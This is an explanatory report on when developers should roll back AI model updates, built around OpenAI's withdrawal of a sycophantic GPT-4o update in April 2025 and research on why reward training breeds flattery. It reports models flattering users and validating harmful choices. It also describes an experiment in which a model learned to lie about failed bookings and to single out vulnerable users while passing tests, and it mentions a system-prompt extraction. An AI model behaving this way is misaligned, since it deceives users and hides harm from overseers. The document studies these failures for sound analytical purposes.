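# When to revert an AI model update that improved benchmarks but changed the model's character

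## What is a model update, and what counts as a change of character?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. These products keep their names for years, but the models behind them change often. OpenAI put a model called GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this report, an update is any new version of a deployed model, or of the instructions and settings around it, that replaces the one people were using. Most updates improve the product by the developer's own measures. Some also change how the model behaves toward users, and a developer who learns this after release has to decide whether to bring the old version back.

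### How developers make an update

A chat model starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. A base model can continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape how it answers through further training, called post-training.

OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it gives the model a prompt, scores the responses, and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals to produce the score, based on whether the response is correct, helpful, safe, and liked by users.

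How much each signal counts matters as well as what it measures. In the simplest version the developer adds the signals up, each multiplied by a weight:

total reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval + …

If the developer adds a reward term for user approval and leaves the weights on the other reward signals alone, each old signal makes up a smaller share of the total, including any that was keeping flattery down. The model can then become more flattering without anyone deciding that it should. Updates also tend to bundle changes. For example, OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, merges them into one model, and then evaluates the merged model for launch.

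A reward can also change behaviour well outside the setting where the developer applied it. The best-documented case involves "Nerdy", a personality setting that ChatGPT used to offer. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for the setting's playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate without those instructions. Some of the model's own answers then went back into the fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but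 the same mechanism could spread a harmful trait.

Developers can change how an assistant behaves without further training. They place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, and they can rewrite it in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list one such change on January 22, 2026, when the company used the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Developers can also change product settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers and what it retains from earlier chats. Users have no easy way to tell whether a change came from training, the system prompt, or a product setting.

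### What developers check before release

In May 2025 OpenAI described four kinds of check on a candidate model. They differ a good deal in what they can pick up.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed prompts, without live users. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow a clean comparison between the old and new versions, but they detect only the problems somebody thought to test for.

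Safety evaluations are launch-blocking, meaning they can stop a release by themselves. In 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, and tested its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or bioweapons. It had some tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. A model could therefore pass the blocking tests and still give bad advice to an ordinary, well-meaning person.

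In expert hands-on testing, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the candidate model for a while. They can notice problems that no other test covers. But their findings are the judgment of a handful of people, sometimes only a sense that something is off, and are hard to weigh against good test scores.

The last check is a small A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to some users and compares its results with the old version's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only check on the list that involves ordinary users with their own problems. But it measures what those users like in aggregate, so a fault that people enjoy will look like an improvement.

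In the spring of 2025, none of OpenAI's deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the habit of seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The tests therefore did not catch the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that April.

### Character, ability and faulty settings

Character here means the stable ways a model treats people and facts across tasks, including its candour, warmth and caution, and its honesty about its own work. The definition describes a pattern in the output and makes no claim about feelings or an inner self. Excessive praise in one reply is noise, but it counts as a trait if the model praises weak code, poems and business plans alike.

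Users may say a model has "got worse" because its character changed, but also because it lost some ability or because something broke in the software around it.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent. The increased use of one word would alone count as a quirk of style, but the overfamiliarity is a small example of a change in character because it concerns how the model treats the person it is answering.

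One episode from early 2026 includes an example of each of the other two. On January 10, according to OpenAI, the company reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster replies. This deliberately traded answer quality for speed, so users could expect somewhat worse answers to hard questions at those settings. The same change unintentionally reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting too, so people who had asked for more thinking got less until OpenAI restored the old level on February 4. Retraining the model would not have fixed this second reduction, because the fault was in the configuration.

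A developer can find a wrong setting by comparing configurations, and can usually find a loss of ability by rerunning the benchmarks. Faults in character are harder to identify because character is difficult to measure and people disagree about what they want. Some like a chatty, affectionate assistant and others cannot stand one. Nobody can call a change of character a fault without some statement of how the model is supposed to behave.

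### The standard: published behaviour specifications

Several developers now publish guidelines for how their models should behave. OpenAI has had its Model Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Microsoft followed with its own rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). One practical reason to publish is that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature", as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts it.

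The Model Spec ranks instructions by giving each principle one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root principle. OpenAI sets System-level principles, and neither users nor developers who build on the model can change them. Developers can change Developer-level principles. Users can switch off User-level principles, but only by asking explicitly. Guidelines have the least authority, and the model may depart from them when the context suggests it should.

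The boundary between the two lowest levels matters most for judging an update. As of March 2026, OpenAI placed tone and style among the guidelines, so a model could adapt them to the user without being told to. It placed truthfulness and objectivity at the User level and wrote that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Under that scheme, a model can become casual with a casual user, but it breaks the rules if it starts agreeing with the user's factual claims because the user seems to want agreement.

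OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. The reason it gave, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five values as its main headings, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

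- faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people are trying to achieve and helping them pursue it;
- minimising harm, through firm safety boundaries and attention to foreseeable consequences;
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows, does and is unsure of;
- human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves;
- care for the people its work affects, including respect for social and professional norms.

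One new example in the revised Model Spec illustrates the conduct OpenAI wants. A user who once told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight. OpenAI prefers that the model ask whether this is a deliberate exception. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described the example in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), which compares the new text with the August 18 version.

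The same comparison shows that OpenAI removed the August version's entire chapter on style, which had entries on being warm, loving humanity, formatting and brevity in speech. OpenAI now says it deliberately leaves many details of style and personality open to users' preferences. It kept objectivity as a stronger default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear, Newsroom America reported.

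Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI was wrong to classify some of this as style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote, "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," and contrasted OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. The classification would matter in practice if an update left GPT noticeably colder. In August a critic could have pointed to an entry on warmth, but now the critic would have to argue from the broader value of care or from what users say they prefer. An update that made the model flatter people at the expense of the truth would still clearly breach the spec.

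A specification has limits as a standard for judging an update. OpenAI aims to write its Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour and says the models do not yet fully comply, so a gap between the two does not prove that the latest update caused it. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so it does not apply to a wrong thinking-time setting. When training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. It is a bit uncomfortable that the company being judged can change the standard, but OpenAI publishes each version with a log of changes, so others can see when it does.

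OpenAI also measures its models against the document. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts with help from AI models, covering 225 specific requirements. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. There were also fewer than three prompts per requirement on average, so a model could fail one requirement completely and lose only about half a percentage point overall.

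### What a developer can do about a bad change

Once a developer has decided that a change is a fault, it has roughly six options.

- It can hold the update back before launch and keep the current model in service.
- It can roll back, returning users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in June 2025 with an o4-mini update less than a week old, after automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags.
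- It can change the system prompt, which alters behaviour without retraining.
- It can retire one personality setting and leave the rest of the product alone.
- It can offer both versions, as OpenAI did by keeping its older o3 model in a settings menu for paying users, with retirement set for August 2026.
- It can fix forward, leaving the update in service while it prepares a corrected one. On October 29, 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of its Free and Go plans to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

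Developers often combine these. To reduce mentions of goblins, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 began training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

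## What happened when OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o?

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It had scored well on the company's tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. By the following Tuesday, OpenAI was removing it from the last accounts because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's April 29 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

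OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an article in The New York Times, later gave the employees' version, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on how clearly staff had identified the fault before launch.

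### How HH won the trials

According to the employees, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to make it better at science and coding and to improve vaguer traits such as intuition. They gave the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations to some users in A/B tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

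People at OpenAI cared about that second result. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, recalled that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 and that some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended it to the newspaper by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. But some people may also return because they enjoy the praise.

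OpenAI said much less about this stage in its May account, and did not mention HH by name or the daily return rate. It said its offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those testing behaviour, and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model.

### The warning and the decision to launch

HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off. The model was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

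OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, with some expert testers saying that the model "felt" slightly off and some more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it says nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing of this update.

Both accounts could be accurate. The Slack discussion may have happened outside the formal testing, or the testers' reports may have used other words for the same thing. The employees may also have remembered a sharper warning than they gave, since they were talking after the update had become a public embarrassment. If the testers had already identified the fault, OpenAI overruled more than a feeling of unease. It overruled a specific warning that it could have checked before launch, for instance by asking HH to judge some terrible business plans.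 The employees' version deserves some weight because it is more specific and several people support parts of it. Internal messages could settle the question, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, listed their contents among its open questions.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

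Neither account names the person who made that decision. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorised the release and what performance threshold the update had to meet. The motive is uncertain too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the newspaper's investigation, says that management approved HH to prioritise engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only that performance metrics won out over vibes. Managers would have launched HH whether they were chasing usage or trusted a measured result more than a colleague's impression.

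This is the evidence OpenAI had when it decided:

| Check before launch | Result for HH | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and safety evaluations | Positive: among the highest-scoring candidates | Employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Positive: "generally looked good" | OpenAI |
| Users' preferences in the A/B test | Positive | Both |
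| Daily return rate in the A/B test | Positive | Employees |
| Expert hands-on testing | Negative: slightly off, by OpenAI's account; too flattering and too eager to prolong the chat, by the employees' | Both, with different wording |
| Deployment test for sycophancy | Did not exist | Both |
| Deployment tests for mirroring the user and for emotional reliance | Did not exist; OpenAI was studying both, but only as research | OpenAI |

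Most of the entries are positive, but none of the positive ones measured whether HH told people unwelcome truths. The problem showed up only in the one check that didn't produce a number.

OpenAI could have measured the update's sycophancy before release. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI had nothing similar. Georgetown Law pointed to two sets of test questions that anyone could download. The newspaper reported that OpenAI was working on such a test but had not finished it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, argued that a sycophancy test would address only this one failure, and called for tests of everything in the Model Spec that a model might get wrong. Even those tests would not have entirely removed the April dilemma, because testers could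 still have had doubts that no score confirmed.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out HH on Thursday, April 24 and Friday, April 25, expecting users to find the update fairly subtle. The release note, dated April 25, mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That last phrase may well be a kinder description of a trait the Model Behavior team had complained about, which was that HH was too eager to keep conversations going.

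Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He soon conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing flattery, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which first reported on the update on April 26.

Over the weekend of April 26 and 27, OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback while users posted screenshots. One user had proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick", and the model called the idea "genius" and praised it as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced that answer from Reddit. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* that another user claimed to feel like both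 "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." A third user reported telling ChatGPT that they had decided to stop taking medication, and said it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." The BBC's Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

Users chose which screenshots to post, and some were trying to provoke the model, so the examples do not show how often it answered like this. But OpenAI had far more data than the public and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was not what it wanted. OpenAI wrote in its May account that, besides flattering users, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

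Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt. A user known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Willison published a comparison. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with instructions to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The fault came from training, and the new system prompt was a stopgap. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined badly. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had suggested that the old prompt was to blame, writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison accepted that explanation at first, then added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about matching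 the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer.

On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they reviewed what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was still calling its explanation an "early assessment" on May 2, so it had started the rollback before it fully understood the cause. That was sensible, because it needed to know only that the old version behaved better.

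On Tuesday, April 29, Altman announced that free users were fully back on the earlier version and said he hoped paying users would follow later that day. OpenAI published its first statement and added a line to the release notes about "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)".

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI changed the prompt roughly two days after it finished the rollout and began the rollback a day after that. This was quick for a company that had no test to confirm what users were complaining about, but less impressive given that its own testers had raised concerns before the rollout began.

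### Which version came back

OpenAI did not say exactly which version it restored. The April statement called it "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", and the May account called it "the previous GPT‑4o version". Outside sources disagree about which version it was.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from the previous November.

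The evidence that OpenAI returned to the March version is much stronger. The release notes list GPT-4o updates on November 20, January 29, March 27 and April 25, with no other new version of GPT-4o between the last two. On April 29 OpenAI wrote that it had "reverted the most recent update", which suggests that it restored the March 27 version. A return to November would have undone the January and March updates as well. The naming may explain the confusion, though this is a guess. Developers could at first use the March version only under the rolling label "chatgpt-4o-latest", so anyone looking for an earlier version with a date in its name might have found the November one. The DeepLearning.AI article also says that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", whereas OpenAI wrote only that some of them were more concerned about those things, so the article's details call for some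 caution.

GG also had a sycophancy problem. Altman complained on X about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", as Nolan quotes him. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* quotes a user who wrote in late March that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". eWeek also traced the trouble to the March 27 update. During March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Since GG came out only on March 27, some of those emails may have been about an earlier version.

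Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose GG anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI said in its March release note that the model wrote cleaner code that compiled and ran more reliably, and that it handled long, complicated instructions better. Willison noted that on the day of its release the model took second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. An older version might have flattered people less, but it would immediately have been a worse tool for people who used ChatGPT for programming.

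The rollback was defensible as an emergency measure. The restored version had already been in service for a month, so OpenAI knew how it behaved at scale, and it was a clear improvement on the withdrawn update. But "more balanced" only meant more balanced than that update, and neither of OpenAI's statements mentioned considering the technical gains when deciding how far to go back. A reader could easily have concluded that the rollback had solved the problem.

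GPT-4o remained the default until August, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced it, to the dismay of some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that throughout the spring and summer ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The newspaper did not sort the cases by model version, so they don't show how much harm an older version would have prevented. But they suggest that the sycophancy that remained in GG was more than a minor annoyance.

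### What OpenAI promised to change

In its statement of April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, strengthen its safeguards for honesty, widen its evaluations and let more users test models before release. It also planned to give people more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, including a choice of default personalities. Willison called the statement "relatively thin", and it did not mention that expert testers had raised concerns.

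The May 2 account disclosed the testers' concerns and contained firmer commitments about how OpenAI would release models. OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking concerns, and stop a launch on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
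- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and comment on it before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's first commitment was that testers' doubts alone could stop a release. In April, it had let good A/B results outweigh those doubts. Willison welcomed the new account and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake had been to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

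But "could" is imprecise, and OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who makes the final decision. Experienced testers will probably find something slightly off in almost any new model, so a company that stopped for every such remark would rarely release anything. Without a threshold, managers could see the same evidence as in April, decide that the doubts were too vague to count, and launch without technically breaking the promise. Outsiders also had little means of checking. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

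## Why can an update score better and behave worse?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flattering because of changes in training. OpenAI's May account lists several candidate improvements that went into the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

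Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift. Outsiders can't check that diagnosis because the company published neither the reward weights nor results for the separate changes. It is still plausible, because ordinary numbers are enough to produce such a shift.

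### How harmless changes add up

Suppose a developer scores every answer on a main signal, which covers correctness and helpfulness, and on user approval. The two weights sum to 1, and w is the weight on approval:

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

In an invented example, someone shows the model a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer is 0.4 higher on approval and 0.3 lower on the main signal. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when 0.4w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), which happens when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

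Now let approval start with no weight at all, and let three separate changes each add 0.15.

| Changes merged | Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.645 |
| Any two | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.735 |

The candid answer still wins after any one or two of the changes, but it narrowly loses after all three. A team that tested each change alone and checked only which answer won would approve them all. The margin is more informative, because each change cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.105.

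In the real case, only one of the changes OpenAI named was a reward for approval. Memory could also have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Better evidence has since appeared in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. It counted how often the models failed to challenge claims they should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so these figures are a poor guide to how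 often this happens in ordinary use, but they suggest that a memory feature can change a model's character without any retraining.

### Over-optimisation

Training harder on the same reward can also make a model behave worse, because any reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Machine-learning researchers use "over-optimisation" for the point at which further training on the reward makes the model worse at what the developer wants.

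Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model to score well on a small reward model while tracking the large one's score. Both scores rose at first, but after a while the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising.

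For one method, in which the system draws many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is how far the model's output has moved from where it started, α is the early gain per unit of movement, and β is the rate at which the damage builds up. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. A developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point therefore loses the entire gain, even though the measured reward rises throughout.

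More preference data delays the decline. Gao and colleagues saw that but could not find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons people have supplied and K is how far the developer lets the model move. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human judges. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, the formula is bad news for anyone hoping to buy their way out with more ratings. Ignoring constants, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Letting the model move further than log M adds no benefit and risks over-optimisation.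 A developer that trains one update after another against much the same ratings should expect to reach that limit.

Random error in the ratings would not by itself explain why a model behaves worse. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward equals true quality plus well-behaved noise, true quality still rises with training, but by less than the reward suggests. A decline requires a more damaging problem, such as errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

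In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to agree with false beliefs. In the standard idealised model of this training, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(s × reward), where s measures how hard the developer optimises. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(s × reward) than correcting ones. When s is high, a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common, even if the typical flattering answer scores badly.

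Under the formula, the shift in the invented example above is gradual rather than sudden. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time before training, and s is 10. After training, it flatters about 1% of the time with no weight on approval, 3% with one change, 9% with two and 23% with all three. Each change makes training suppress flattery less, and with the third, training begins to encourage it. Someone who measured flattery directly would have noticed the increase well before then.

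Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Stronger optimisation made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. An average over all the questions could easily stay flat, or even improve, while the model became less honest on about a third of them.

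### Where the taste for agreement comes from

Reward models learn from comparisons in which people see two answers and pick one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the classic study of what leads people to pick an answer. It used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. It then used a regression to estimate how much each feature helped an answer get picked. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about six points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. People also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

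The same researchers tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which has since been retired. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the user. The preference model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test somewhat favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, so it could find the same weakness.

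Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who did their work at Meta, have since complicated the story that people simply like agreement. They separated cases where agreement was warranted from cases where it wasn't, and examined three datasets:

- in hh-rlhf, where paid workers compared answers, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 10.6 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one;
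- in Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, the gap was 8.6 points;
- in Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from people in five countries in order to study diverse values, it was 1.5 points.

In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, where it does no harm. On moral and interpersonal claims that did not hold up, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A developer can therefore reach quite different conclusions about agreement depending on whom it asks and what they judge.

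Thumbs ratings may be particularly prone to rewarding sycophancy, because the person who presses the button also wrote the prompt, and someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to favour an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from a prompt's own author produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, because voters there judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

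Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not automatically remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on 20 such sets of rules, and on 20 opposite sets that played down the same values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, against 36.93% for the others. The difference is modest, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they expected trouble. Values picked at random gave mixed results. But the gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end, so longer training might well have widened it.

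### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Five months before the GPT-4o failure, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from user ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model gave each user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

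The model started out well behaved and became harmful within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to give it.

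In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else sensible advice. An average satisfaction score would not have revealed this, because 98% of users were getting good answers and the other 2% were giving a thumbs-up.

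Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. When another model filtered out bad conversations, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but discouraged people from booking instead.

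The experiment used simulated users, whose reactions the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. Nothing suggests that the April GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people in this way. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one reward among several, whereas user feedback was nearly the only reward in the experiment. The experiment is better evidence about tests than about GPT-4o, because it shows that a model can pass a general test for sycophancy and still behave terribly toward the few people whose ratings encouraged it to.

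### Warmth and accuracy

A deliberate change in style can also make a model more flattering, even when no one's ratings are involved. Developers often want a friendlier model, but training for warmth can also make it less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature.

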